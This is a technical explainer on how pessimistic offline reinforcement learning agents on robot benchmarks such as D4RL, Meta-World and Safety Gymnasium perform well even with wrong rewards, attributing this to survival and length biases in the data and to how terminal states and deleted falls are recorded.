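An agent that stays within its data can still be bad at its task. It will perform well whatever its reward if the data contain only one way to stay within them and that way is excellent. When there are many ways, most of them useless, the agent needs the reward to choose between them. Li and colleagues call the first kind of data positively biased. They trained about 16,000 agents, using more than 80,000 hours of computation, to measure how much this bias helps on standard benchmarks.

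### What counts as favourable data

Write V_true(π) for the expected discounted return of a policy π under the true reward, and π* for the policy that maximises it. A policy solves the earlier constrained problem, maximising the dataset's reward r without leaving the data, to within δ if its return under r is at most δ below the constrained optimum and its discounted time outside the data is at most δ. A dataset is positively biased with gap g if, for every reward r in a chosen class and every such policy π,

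V_true(π*) − V_true(π) ≤ g + O(δ)

where O(δ) is a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δ. Li and colleagues express the degree of bias as 1/g, so it is infinite when g is zero.

Under this definition, a zero reward is the hardest case. If every step has zero reward, all policies that stay inside the data solve the constrained problem equally well, so the definition requires all of them to do well on the true task. Any other reward narrows the set of solutions. In an experiment, a negated reward can still do more damage, because training produces only one policy. The negated reward pushes that policy towards the worst behaviour available, while with a zero reward the details of the algorithm determine which policy is learned.

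### Where the bias comes from

Expert recordings are the simplest case. If an optimal policy produced all the data, following that policy is the only way to stay within the data, so g is zero for any reward. If the recorded policy is deterministic but somewhat worse than optimal, g is the amount by which it falls short.

Skilled demonstrators don't guarantee a positive bias, though. Suppose a driver takes a disastrous turning once in a thousand trips and the recording continues afterwards. Behaviour cloning would nearly always copy the usual turning, but because the disastrous one is also in the data, a pessimistic agent with a bad enough reward might take it every time. Li and colleagues make the same point about experts who occasionally choose very poor actions.

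Data from mediocre policies can be favourable if recording stops after mistakes. Longer recordings are then better ones, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. They give two rules for collecting data that are enough to produce it:

- Stop recording before the reward drops more than a small amount e below its maximum. An agent that stays inside the data then loses at most e per step. With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, its total loss is at most 10, when the best conceivable return is 100.
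- Leave out any action after which even the best policy would do noticeably worse.

For tasks with a fixed maximum length, the paper gives a simpler condition: every full-length recording must have a return close to the best possible. Such recordings can be rare, as long as the data cover what the optimal policy does. A correlation between length and return isn't enough, because even one full-length recording of a robot standing idle would give the agent a low-return way to stay inside the data.

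If the software marks a task's goal as a terminal state, successful recordings count as the longest, even though the best ones are short. The runs to the key in the grid world also count as the longest.

### The theorem and its two routes

The main theorem combines this definition with the earlier result that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the constrained problem. For the learned policy π̂, with high probability,

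V_true(π*) − V_true(π̂) ≤ g + O(ι)

where ι = δ + κ(δ) + ε collects the tolerance, the incentive to leave the data and the errors that vanish as the dataset grows. The last step of the proof is short. The earlier result places π̂ among the policies that solve the constrained problem to within ι, and the definition of positive bias says that all of those do well at the true task. Everything specific to the task is therefore in g, and the theorem gives no way to find g for a particular dataset.

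Li and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning is "doubly robust", a term borrowed from methods for evaluating policies. The agent learns a near-optimal policy if either the reward is right or the data are favourable, provided the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data cover the optimal policy. The reward only needs to be approximately right. If its error is at most e on every recorded step, g is at most 2e/(1 − γ), which is 2 for e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

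An agent that learns by trial and error has only its reward to guide it to a good policy. It can explore anywhere, so the reward has to rank good and bad behaviour correctly throughout the environment, including in states that no recorded data would cover.

### Three robots, five kinds of data

D4RL is a widely used collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues used its data for three robots, Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Each robot has five datasets. "Random" comes from an untrained policy, "medium" from a partly trained one, and "expert" from a well-trained one. "Medium-replay" contains the varied experience gathered while training a policy to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data.

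They trained agents with the true reward and with three wrong ones: zero on every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the negative of the true reward. The five algorithms were ATAC, PSPI, CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer. Each final score is an average over ten training runs, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and D4RL's reference expert gets 100.

The table gives ATAC's scores on six of the 15 datasets, next to the average score of the recordings and the score of behaviour cloning.

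| Dataset | Recordings | Cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
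| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, agents trained with any of the three wrong rewards scored higher than the agent trained with the true one, and far higher than behaviour cloning. This dataset has the clearest length bias, with scores almost proportional to how long the robot stayed up. The recorded robot fell after 457 steps on average, while the agents with wrong rewards kept going for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed. They must also have hopped forwards, because a Hopper that stands still gets only about a third of the expert's reward. The recordings showed the robot hopping, so agents that stayed close to the recorded behaviour kept hopping too.

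The wrong rewards' lead over the true reward is smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls from the data with wrong rewards, but not from the data with the true reward. When they also deleted the falls from the true-reward data, the true reward's score rose from 84.8 to 88.1.

The hopper-medium-replay data contain many ways to stay upright, and there the wrong rewards lowered scores a great deal. PSPI is the clearest example. With the true reward, its agents stayed up for all 1,000 steps and scored 101.4. With zero rewards they stayed up just as long but scored only 32.4, about what a robot would get for standing still. Pessimism had kept the agent inside the data, as the theory predicts, but staying inside the data no longer ensured useful behavior.

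HalfCheetah can't fall, so its recordings all have the same length and no length bias is possible. On halfcheetah-medium, the wrong rewards gave about the same score as behaviour cloning. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, they did much worse than cloning because the data contain both slow and fast running. A negated reward makes slow running the better choice, and ATAC's score of 41.0 is close to the average of the medium recordings. On halfcheetah-expert, the wrong rewards did almost no harm, even without a length bias, because nearly everything recorded is good.

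Varied offline data raise the best score an agent can reach with the true reward, as the 101.5 on hopper-medium-replay shows, but a wrong reward can also harm the policy more when the data are varied. These results go against a common view that offline data should be as varied as possible.

### When the algorithm is the problem

The same wrong rewards affected algorithms very differently. On walker2d-medium, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but 2.0 with zero rewards, 1.2 with random ones and 14.5 with negated ones. ATAC never fell below 72 on the same data.

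The wrong rewards alone can't explain CQL's collapse, because its score dropped to 2.1 even when Li and colleagues kept the true reward and only deleted the recorded falls. They suspect that training becomes unstable when the data contain no endings. A larger network of the kind they used for ATAC didn't help. On halfcheetah-medium, where there were no falls to delete, CQL scored about 43 with every wrong reward, the same as ATAC.

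Deleting the recorded falls also lowered IQL's performance more than replacing the true reward did. On walker2d-medium, IQL scored 78.4 with the original data, between 53 and 72 with the wrong rewards, and 39.3 with the true reward but the falls deleted.

Favourable data were not enough for CQL or IQL. Data from an optimal policy have, in theory, an infinite positive bias, but when trained on hopper-expert with zero rewards, CQL scored 0.7 and IQL 66.7, while ATAC and PSPI both scored about 111. This fits the theory, which covers ATAC and PSPI but not CQL or IQL.

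On many datasets, the Decision Transformer's scores hardly changed with the reward. On walker2d-medium, all four scores were between 75.5 and 76.6. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because it doesn't explicitly maximise returns. That makes it closer to an imitator, so its stable scores are weaker evidence for the survival instinct than ATAC's success is.

### Robot arms and a success signal

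The second set of experiments used 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer, pushing an object or inserting a peg. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded ten runs of a ready-made program that solves it and 100 runs of the same program with random noise added to its actions. They then tested the trained agents on goals not in the data.

With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally did as well as behaviour cloning or better. In the peg task, cloning succeeded in 58% of attempts, while ATAC succeeded in 82% with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards, 83% with random rewards and 92% with negated rewards. In the pushing task, cloning succeeded in 19% of attempts, while ATAC succeeded in 48% with either the true reward or zero rewards, 34% with random rewards and 27% with negated rewards. In the drawer-opening task, ATAC succeeded in only 35%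 of attempts with zero rewards, compared with 88% for cloning, but ATAC also did worse than cloning when it had the true reward.

Success with the random and negated rewards is surprising because both give between 0 and 1 per step, so a failed attempt that lasts 500 steps collects far more reward than a quick success. A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows how pessimism can outweigh this. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998 here, which puts the lowest allowed value at −1,000. If a failed attempt receives a reward of 1 on every step, those rewards are worth about 316 at the start. The unknown future after step 500, valued at that minimum, is worth about −368 at the start, for a total of about −52. A successful attempt is worth at least zero, so it has the higher value.

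With the discount factor of 0.99 used for D4RL, the distant penalty would hardly count and the result would reverse. The failed attempt would be worth about 98, and a success after 50 steps would be worth at most about 40.

The calculation also depends on a change Li and colleagues made to the benchmark. In the original Meta-World, every recording lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, and they say such data have no positive bias in general. They instead ended each episode when the arm reached its goal and marked the final state as terminal. The agents with wrong rewards therefore still received information about success from the terminal markers.

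### Tuning on the true task

The true reward also influenced the results through the choice of settings. For ATAC and PSPI, Li and colleagues tried four values of β, the weight on agreement with the data, from 0.1 to 100. For each combination of dataset and reward, they picked the value whose agents scored best on the true task. They tuned CQL and IQL in a similar way, but not the Decision Transformer. About 6,600 of the training runs were only for this tuning on D4RL and Meta-World.

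On hopper-medium, the best β for ATAC was 10 with the true reward, 100 with zero or random rewards, and 1 with negated ones. Someone who has only a wrong reward could not work out from the data which of these to use. The scores therefore show that a suitable amount of pessimism can produce a good policy from wrong rewards, but not that someone without the true reward would find that amount. Li and colleagues list the chosen values without the scores of the rejected ones, so it is hard to judge how much the results depend on the choice.

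Tuning can't account for the whole effect. Picking the best of four settings helps only if at least one of them already produces a policy that hops, and the agents with the true reward had the same advantage. The final scores also come from ten new training runs, which guards against reporting a lucky run. Luck did inflate one tuning result. With random rewards on hopper-medium-expert, PSPI averaged 101.1 during tuning but 58.8 in the new runs.

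The chosen values of β also follow a pattern the theory would predict. A smaller β allows more pessimism, which a misleading reward should need. The best β for ATAC was 1 or less on 14 of the 15 D4RL datasets with negated rewards, but on only eight with the true reward.

### Putting a number on the bias

Li and colleagues propose to estimate a dataset's bias from the scores themselves. Let J* be an estimate of the best possible score and J_min the lowest score an algorithm gets with zero, random and negated rewards. The estimate is

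J* / max(J* − J_min, 0)

If J* is the reference expert's score of 100, ATAC's scores give estimates of about 11.8 for hopper-medium, 1.9 for hopper-medium-replay and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. The estimate for hopper-expert is infinite because even the lowest score is above 100.

The estimate depends on the algorithm as much as on the data. With CQL's scores, hopper-expert gets an estimate of about 1.01, nearly the lowest possible value, instead of infinity. A low estimate also doesn't necessarily mean that the reward mattered. On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scored 2.2 with the true reward and with all three wrong ones, but the estimate is only 1.02 because every score was poor. Comparing an algorithm's wrong-reward scores with its true-reward score would show whether a low estimate comes from the wrong rewards or from poor performance under any reward.

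### An earlier sighting

The robustness to wrong rewards was already partly known. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) searched D4RL for tasks in which a zero or constant reward does not give good results. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) wanted datasets for testing rewards learned from people's preferences. Such a test is uninformative if an agent can do well with no reward information, so they replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward.

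Their main table covers 17 datasets and uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. On halfcheetah-medium, AWR scored 4,096 with the true reward, 3,984 with the constant reward and 3,898 with zero reward. In a maze task, by contrast, the score fell from 134.6 with the true reward to about 30 without it. The maze data show an agent travelling to randomly chosen places, so the goal can't be inferred from the recordings. Shin and colleagues kept five datasets on which the reward made a substantial difference.

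They attribute the good results on expert data to the similarity between many offline algorithms and behaviour cloning. With a zero reward, AWR is identical to cloning, because no action turns out better than any other and every recorded action gets the same weight. These results therefore show that cloning is competitive on much of D4RL. Cloning scored only 53.3 on hopper-medium, however, so ATAC's 94.0 there needs a further explanation. AWR also learned poorly in some of the tests even with the true reward, which left less room for a wrong reward to lower its score. On hopper-expert, it scored 572 with the true reward, only half its score on the medium data.

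The Hopper results in the table suggest the survival bias familiar from imitation learning. The constant reward did better than zero on all five Hopper datasets, for instance by 1,193 to 964 on hopper-medium. The constant is the average reward, which is positive for Hopper, so it favours longer recordings. On HalfCheetah, where length can't vary, neither reward was consistently better. Shin and colleagues don't discuss this difference between Hopper and HalfCheetah, and with three training runs per score, some of it may be noise.

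A reward can steer an agent toward different behaviors only if the data contain several ways to behave, as the data in their other experiments did. They recorded 1,000 random runs of the pole-balancing task, each exactly 200 steps long, with the pole free to swing below the track. They then used these recordings and different sets of preferences to train one agent to balance the pole and two others to spin it in opposite directions. The balancing agent kept the pole up for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the recordings.

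Li and colleagues recommend routinely training offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as the true one. This would serve the same purpose as the untrained discriminator in imitation learning. They also warn that if the data is biased against what the user wants, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour, and relabelling the data with a different reward would not easily fix this.

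### Missing rewards and later work

In practice, rewards are more often missing than negated, because labelling a large dataset is expensive. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied datasets in which only some steps have rewards. They found that giving every unlabelled step a reward of zero often works well, without learning a reward function from the labelled steps to fill in the rest. The wrong labels introduce a bias, but the additional data can make up for it, and giving some steps more weight than others reduces the bias further.

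Li and colleagues describe this method as labelling missing rewards with the minimum, but zero is the minimum only if the true rewards are never negative. In that case, a zero label can make an unlabelled step look worse than it is but never better. If rewards range from −1 to 0, a zero label gives every unlabelled step the highest possible reward. The method also keeps the true rewards where they are available, so it relies less on favourable data than training with wrong rewards throughout.

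Later work developed learned rewards further. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) theoretically analyses the use of a reward function estimated from labelled data to label a second dataset. *SR-Reward* (2025) replaces all the rewards in a dataset with learned ones and compares the resulting agents with behaviour cloning and with agents trained on the true reward. Its tests include D4RL's walking robots, robot hands and three tasks for robot arms.

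On some D4RL datasets, an agent trained with a learned reward could match one trained with the true reward even if the learned reward contained no information, because ATAC does so with every reward set to zero. An agent trained with the same algorithm and zero rewards would therefore be a useful baseline. Shin and colleagues found that trivial rewards fail on mazes and other varied datasets, so these are a more demanding test of a learned reward.

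Research on corrupted data usually assumes a limit on how much an adversary can change, and designs special algorithms for that limit. Li and colleagues found robustness with existing algorithms even when they changed every reward. But this robustness does not extend to every kind of disturbance. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) altered the actions of trained walking robots during testing. Adversarially chosen changes harmed agents trained offline, including IQL agents, more than agents trained by trial and error. On the four-legged Ant, the offline agents' average reward fell below zero. This is probably because the altered actions push the robot into states that its recorded data never covered, where it can no longer stay close to that data.

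## How recording a failure as an ending can reverse the incentive

Before training Hopper and Walker2d agents on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step in which the robot fell. If they had kept the falls and marked them as endings, an agent trained on negated rewards would have had an incentive to fall as soon as possible. Like the biases in imitation learning, this incentive depends on the value the algorithm assigns to what follows the last recorded step.

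### A fall that counts as staying inside the data

A terminal flag in effect adds an absorbing state to the dataset. Li and colleagues point out that on the Hopper task this state is unsafe, because the robot is lying on the ground. An agent can then "stay within support by falling".

The implicit constraint against leaving the data therefore no longer rules out a fall. In the example with the loop and the exit, if the exit led to a terminal state, every later step would stay inside the data without penalty. Looping and leaving would then both satisfy the constraint, so the reward alone would determine which is better. Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety only when every state in the dataset is safe, and a recorded fall violates that condition.

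Li and colleagues removed the whole terminal step instead of just switching off its flag, because the next state of a terminal step in D4RL is only a placeholder. Without the flag, an algorithm would look up the value of a state that the robot never reached. Each edited recording stops just before the fall, so what follows is unknown and a pessimistic algorithm gives it a very low value.

### One exit, recorded in three ways

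The example of the loop and the exit shows how much the incentive depends on how the ending is recorded. As before, γ is 0.9, every step has the same reward, and the algorithm assigns a value of −20 to an unknown future. The table gives the value of staying in the loop forever and the value of leaving under three ways of treating the ending. These calculations are not from Li and colleagues.

| Reward per step | Staying | Leaving, ending missing from the data | Leaving, ending recorded with value zero | Leaving, ending recorded as continuing at the same reward |
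|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −19: agent stays | −1: agent leaves | −10: indifferent |
| 0 | 0 | −18: agent stays | 0: indifferent | 0: indifferent |
| +1 | +10 | −17: agent stays | +1: agent stays | +10: indifferent |

All nine results follow from one comparison. Let c be the reward per step and u the value that the algorithm gives to the ending. Staying is worth c/(1 − γ) and leaving is worth c + γu, so leaving is better exactly when

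u > c/(1 − γ)

The agent leaves if the ending is worth more than staying forever. With rewards between −1 and 1, staying is worth between −10 and 10. A missing ending is worth −20, which is below that range, so the agent stays whatever the reward. If the ending is worth zero, the agent stays when the reward is positive and leaves when it is negative. An ending that continues at the same reward is worth as much as staying, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

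The column for endings with value zero reproduces the two biases of adversarial imitation. The last column shows the effect of Kostrikov and colleagues' fix, which adds an absorbing state and learns its reward, when the discriminator is untrained.

Li and colleagues do the reverse, removing the absorbing state and relying on pessimism to give unrecorded outcomes a low value. Deleting the falls would not have helped Kostrikov and colleagues, because their imitators have no such pessimism.

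The effect of pessimism also depends on how low a value it assigns. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the data only show an agent going left. Pessimistic algorithms then assign going right a value of −1/(1 − γ), the value of receiving −1 forever. Going left brings consistently high rewards in this example, so that value is low enough to make going right the worse choice.

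In the loop, however, −1/(1 − γ) is −10. If the missing ending had that value and every step had a reward of −1, leaving would be worth −10, the same as staying. Li and colleagues use twice that value, so their agent would still stay.

The same comparison predicts what would have happened if the falls had stayed in the Hopper data as endings worth zero:

- Random rewards between 0 and 1 average 0.5 per step, so the agent would still gain by staying upright.
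- Zero rewards would make it indifferent between standing and falling.
- Negated rewards would favour falling, because a Hopper that stands still receives about −1 per step.

Deleting the falls reverses the last prediction. With γ = 0.99, ten steps that end in a fall then lead to an unknown future valued at −200 or lower, so they are worth about −190 at best. Standing still is better, at about −100. These predictions are untested because Li and colleagues report no Hopper or Walker2d agents trained on wrong rewards with the falls left in.

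### Marking success as an ending

For the robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, Li and colleagues did the opposite and marked success as terminal. This also adds an absorbing state to the data, but one where the agent can safely remain, so it can stay within the data by succeeding.

In the original Meta-World, successful and failed attempts both run to step 500. If every reward is zero, both are worth about −368 at the start, which is the discounted value of the unknown future after step 500. If success ends the episode, a successful attempt is worth zero, while a failed one is still worth −368. Data with equal episode lengths therefore generally has no favourable bias. With negated rewards, the original recordings could even favour failure, because an arm receives more reward when it makes no progress.

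The software sets the value of success to zero. In the theory, the reward inside the absorbing goal state can be anything from −1 to 1, provided the algorithm is pessimistic enough to assign an unfinished recording a value below −1/(1 − γ), the lowest possible value of the goal state.

Survival bias can remain in some datasets even when the goal is terminal. The random and negated rewards in Meta-World are never negative, so an agent would gain by delaying success if the data let it continue indefinitely. If an arm could hover in a recorded loop with a reward of 1 per step, hovering would be worth 500, while success after 50 steps would be worth at most about 48. Pessimism would not discourage the hovering, because the loop is in the data.

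Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the favourable bias can disappear if an unsuccessful recording lasts as long as a successful one. They suggest either adding a final step in which the agent can remain only if it is at the goal, or ending unsuccessful recordings one step early, as in their grid world.

Researchers must know which endings are good before they can treat them differently from bad ones. In Hopper and Walker2d, every terminal step was a failure, so Li and colleagues could delete them all. In a maze with both an exit and a pit, deleting every terminal step would make reaching the exit look as dangerous as falling into the pit, while keeping them all would let an agent with negative rewards avoid further penalties by falling into the pit.

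### The true reward without the falls

As a control, Li and colleagues trained agents with the true reward and the falls deleted. The deletion made the greatest difference to ATAC on hopper-random, a dataset in which an untrained robot falls after 22 steps on average.

| Reward | Recorded falls | Score | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | kept | 5.6 | 79 steps |
| True | deleted | 18.8 | 567 steps |
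| Zero | deleted | 22.6 | 714 steps |
| Random | deleted | 18.4 | 553 steps |
| Negated | deleted | 30.5 | 959 steps |

Deleting the falls accounts for most of the apparent gain from the wrong rewards. Without the control, which deletes the falls but keeps the true reward, each wrong reward would appear to more than triple the score. The deletion alone raised the score by 13.2 points, which is slightly more than the apparent gain from random rewards, about 78% of the gain from zero rewards, and about 53% of the gain from negated rewards. The control's standard error is 4.5 points, so its score is hard to distinguish from the scores with zero and random rewards, though the negated reward's lead over it is clearer.

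The higher scores mostly reflect time spent upright. On another Hopper dataset, PSPI agents with negated rewards stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and scored 31.0, about what a robot gets for standing still. At that rate, 567 steps would score 17.6 and 959 steps 29.7, close to ATAC's results here.

With the falls kept in the data, the true-reward agent earned about twice as much reward per step but soon fell. It may have learned to lunge forwards, since the Hopper's reward includes forward speed and a fall was worth zero. With the falls deleted, the same lunge would lead to an unknown future valued at −200 or lower. The negated reward also penalises forward movement, which could explain why the agents trained on it stayed up longest.

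On most other datasets, deleting the falls had little effect on ATAC and PSPI but severely reduced the performance of IQL and CQL. The table shows scores with the true reward before and after the deletion.

| Dataset | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 5.6 → 18.8 | 7.2 → 17.1 | 7.7 → 1.0 | 3.0 → 1.2 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 101.5 → 99.4 | 101.4 → 99.1 | 61.0 → 6.1 | 79.7 → 4.4 |
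| hopper-expert | 111.1 → 111.4 | 110.9 → 110.9 | 110.3 → 24.3 | 101.2 → 0.6 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 105.9 → 108.9 | 110.0 → 111.7 | 111.0 → 28.0 | 109.3 → −0.2 |
| walker2d-expert | 110.2 → 110.3 | 109.3 → 109.5 | 110.9 → 111.0 | 108.3 → 108.3 |

On all ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets except hopper-random, the deletion changed ATAC's score by at most 5.5 points and PSPI's by at most 7.3. It therefore explains little of the difference between their true-reward and wrong-reward scores on those datasets.

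Despite these small changes, the deletion may still have mattered for the wrong rewards. The true reward is usually positive while the robot is upright, so an agent that receives it should try to stay up whether a fall is worth zero or −200. In the loop example, the agent with a reward of +1 stays in both cases. How the ending is treated changes the agent's choice when rewards are zero or negative, and the control does not cover those cases.

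Li and colleagues suggest that the losses for IQL and CQL may come from instability in the target network, a slowly changing copy of the value network that supplies estimates for next states. Without terminal steps, every estimate depends on another, so errors can build up.

They did not test this explanation, and other results show that missing endings alone are not enough to cause the failure. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, yet on halfcheetah-expert IQL scored 96.8 and CQL 92.3 with the true reward. On walker2d-expert, where the recorded robot hardly ever fell, the deletion made no difference to either algorithm.

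The last states before the deleted falls may matter more, though Li and colleagues do not discuss this. IQL's network has to extrapolate the values of these states, probably from similar states in which the robot is upright and doing well, so it could assign high values to states just before a fall. HalfCheetah recordings stop while the robot is still running, so the same extrapolation would do little harm there.

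This would also explain why ATAC and PSPI did better, since their critics can lower the value of such states. The explanation fits hopper-expert less well. The recorded robot lasted 973 of 1,000 steps on average, so there were few falls to delete, but CQL's score still dropped almost to zero.

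## Where the safe-looking behaviour comes from

Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls to meet the conditions of a safety result, a corollary of their main theorem. If the data contain only safe states and at least one safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent learns, with high probability, to visit only safe states, whatever its reward. They conclude that safe learning from recordings does not need specialised algorithms.

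### What the corollary promises

The people or programs that collected the data need not have been safe, because an experimenter can delete the unsafe states afterwards. The corollary also requires a safe route that begins at the usual starting states and stays in the data throughout, which is harder to check. A car heading for a wall too fast to brake is still in a safe state until it hits the wall. If someone deletes the collision, every remaining state is safe, but no policy can keep the car safe once it is going too fast to brake.

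The guarantee is also weaker for late departures. The theorem bounds the probability that the agent has left the data by step t, weighted by (1 − γ)γ^t and summed over all t. For an agent that always leaves at step T, this sum is γ^T. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.37 for step 100 and 0.007 for step 500. A bound of 0.01 would therefore not rule out a Hopper that fell at step 500 in every run.

### Deleting the unsafe steps

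Li and colleagues tested the corollary on Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots incur a cost for unsafe behaviour such as entering a hazard area. They used 16 datasets of mixed safe and unsafe behaviour, from a point-shaped robot and a car that each perform four tasks at two levels of difficulty. They deleted every step with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI, unmodified, on the rest.

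An agent counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, which corresponds to a total cost of 34.29. The baseline is the specialised safe-learning method that did best on each task, excluding behaviour cloning. The table shows the number of datasets on which each agent met the limit, with its highest cost in parentheses.

| Task | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 2 of 4 (1.25) | 0 of 4 (1.29) | 0 of 4 (1.60) |
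| Circle | 0 of 4 (5.96) | 0 of 4 (5.99) | 1 of 4 (2.53) |
| Goal | 3 of 4 (2.30) | 2 of 4 (2.55) | 3 of 4 (1.31) |
| Push | 4 of 4 (0.96) | 4 of 4 (0.85) | 3 of 4 (1.07) |
| All | 9 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Nine passes out of 16 is a good result for an algorithm not designed for safety, especially as ATAC had less data than the specialised methods. But five of the nine have costs between 0.94 and 1.00. Li and colleagues trained each agent with four strengths of pessimism and kept the safe version with the highest reward, which favours agents close to the cost limit. They used three random seeds and, unlike on D4RL, did not retrain the chosen agents with new seeds.

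The corollary also implies a cost much lower than the limit. No step in the filtered data had any cost, so an agent that stayed inside the data should have a cost of about zero. ATAC's lowest cost on any task was 0.51, or about 17 before normalisation, so on all 16 tasks it must have entered situations that the filter had removed.

ATAC strayed furthest on the circle tasks. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a related benchmark's version of these tasks, in which the agent earns reward for moving along a circle and incurs a cost for leaving a safe region. If the Safety Gymnasium version is similar, the reward may lead the agent out of the safe region. Li and colleagues suspect that these datasets are hard to learn from, since other methods struggle with them too. That can't be the whole explanation, because the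 Constrained Decision Transformer, a specialised method, kept its cost to 0.69 on the easier circle task for the point robot, where ATAC's cost was 2.79.

These agents all trained with the true reward, so the experiment tests filtering, not robustness to wrong rewards. It also can't separate the effect of pessimism from the effect of the filter, because Li and colleagues did not train a behaviour-cloning agent on the filtered data for comparison.

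Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, cloned filtered data on 15 tasks with somewhat stricter cost limits. Cloning only the recordings whose total cost stayed within the limit gave a safe policy on 12 tasks, but filtering short segments instead of whole recordings gave a safe policy on only two. They argue that safety depends on whole manoeuvres, such as steering around a hazard over many steps, and that selecting or reweighting smaller pieces breaks these up.

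Li and colleagues' filter removes single steps, so it breaks up the recordings even more. A pessimistic agent should handle the gaps better than a clone because it plans ahead, and ATAC's results are consistent with that. Running both on the same filtered data would be a fair test.

Choosing better data can also make an unsafe algorithm safe. In Haroon and Fleming's experiments, the Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded the cost limit on eight tasks even with its target set to a fifth of that limit. It became safe when they retrained it on recordings that their method had selected and certified. The certificate covers the training data, not the policy. With their settings, the method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the recordings are unsafe.

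### Standing still for a thousand steps

In the Hopper results, "safe" means only that the episode did not end early. An episode ends if the robot gets too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast, so a robot that stands still counts as safe. To check whether an agent did more than stand still, we can convert its D4RL score back into the task's own points. *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022) gives the scale's reference values as −20.27 points for a random policy and 3,234.3 for the expert.

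The last column leaves out the one point per step for being upright, so it roughly shows an agent's reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. All three agents trained on negated rewards.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Steps | Score | Points | Points beyond one per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | ATAC | 959 | 30.5 | 972 | 14 |
| hopper-medium-replay | PSPI | 1,000 | 31.0 | 989 | −11 |
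| hopper-medium | ATAC | 998 | 91.5 | 2,958 | 1,960 |

The first two agents earned almost nothing for forward movement, though they may have rocked or hopped on the spot. The third used the same algorithm and the same kind of wrong reward as the first, but learned from recordings of a robot that could already hop. All three look equally safe by episode length, and most of the difference in what they achieved comes from the data.

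When Kostrikov and colleagues trained an imitator with an untrained discriminator, it also scored around 1,000 points. That score is harder to interpret without an episode length, because a robot that hopped at the expert's pace and fell after about 310 steps would score the same.

This kind of inactivity is a familiar problem in safe learning from recorded data. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the learned policies are often either unsafe or overly conservative. It attributes this largely to the difficulty of estimating a new policy's performance from data that other policies produced.

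### Who supplied the safety

Much of the safety in these experiments comes from decisions people made before training. The Hopper task's designers chose to end an episode when the robot tips over, and Li and colleagues deleted the falls. The Safety Gymnasium benchmark labels the cost of every step, and the filter relies on those labels.

Operators of physical robots often interrupt a run just before something goes wrong. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, point out that the last recorded state may then look safe even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into an obstacle. They say existing safe-learning methods can overlook such states when the data contain few or no violations, because those methods treat all the data as equally safe.

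Xue and colleagues add knowledge that the recordings lack. They use a language model to turn a written description of the hazard into a deliberately strict cost function, and a simulator fitted to the data to generate the missing accidents. If a few real violations are available (at most 100 steps), the cost function must detect all of them. They report that this improved safety by more than 400% on data without violations.

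Pessimism can also deal with the same problem by giving a very low value to whatever follows the last recorded step. The methods Xue and colleagues criticise mostly learn costs from examples of unsafe behaviour or copy recorded actions selectively. Their failures therefore don't contradict the corollary, but they show that safe recordings alone are not enough for many algorithms.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that keeping an agent close to its data does not make it safe in general, because ordinary datasets may include unsafe states. They start from data without such states, but note that even a policy fitted only to safe data has no strict guarantee of staying safe when it runs.

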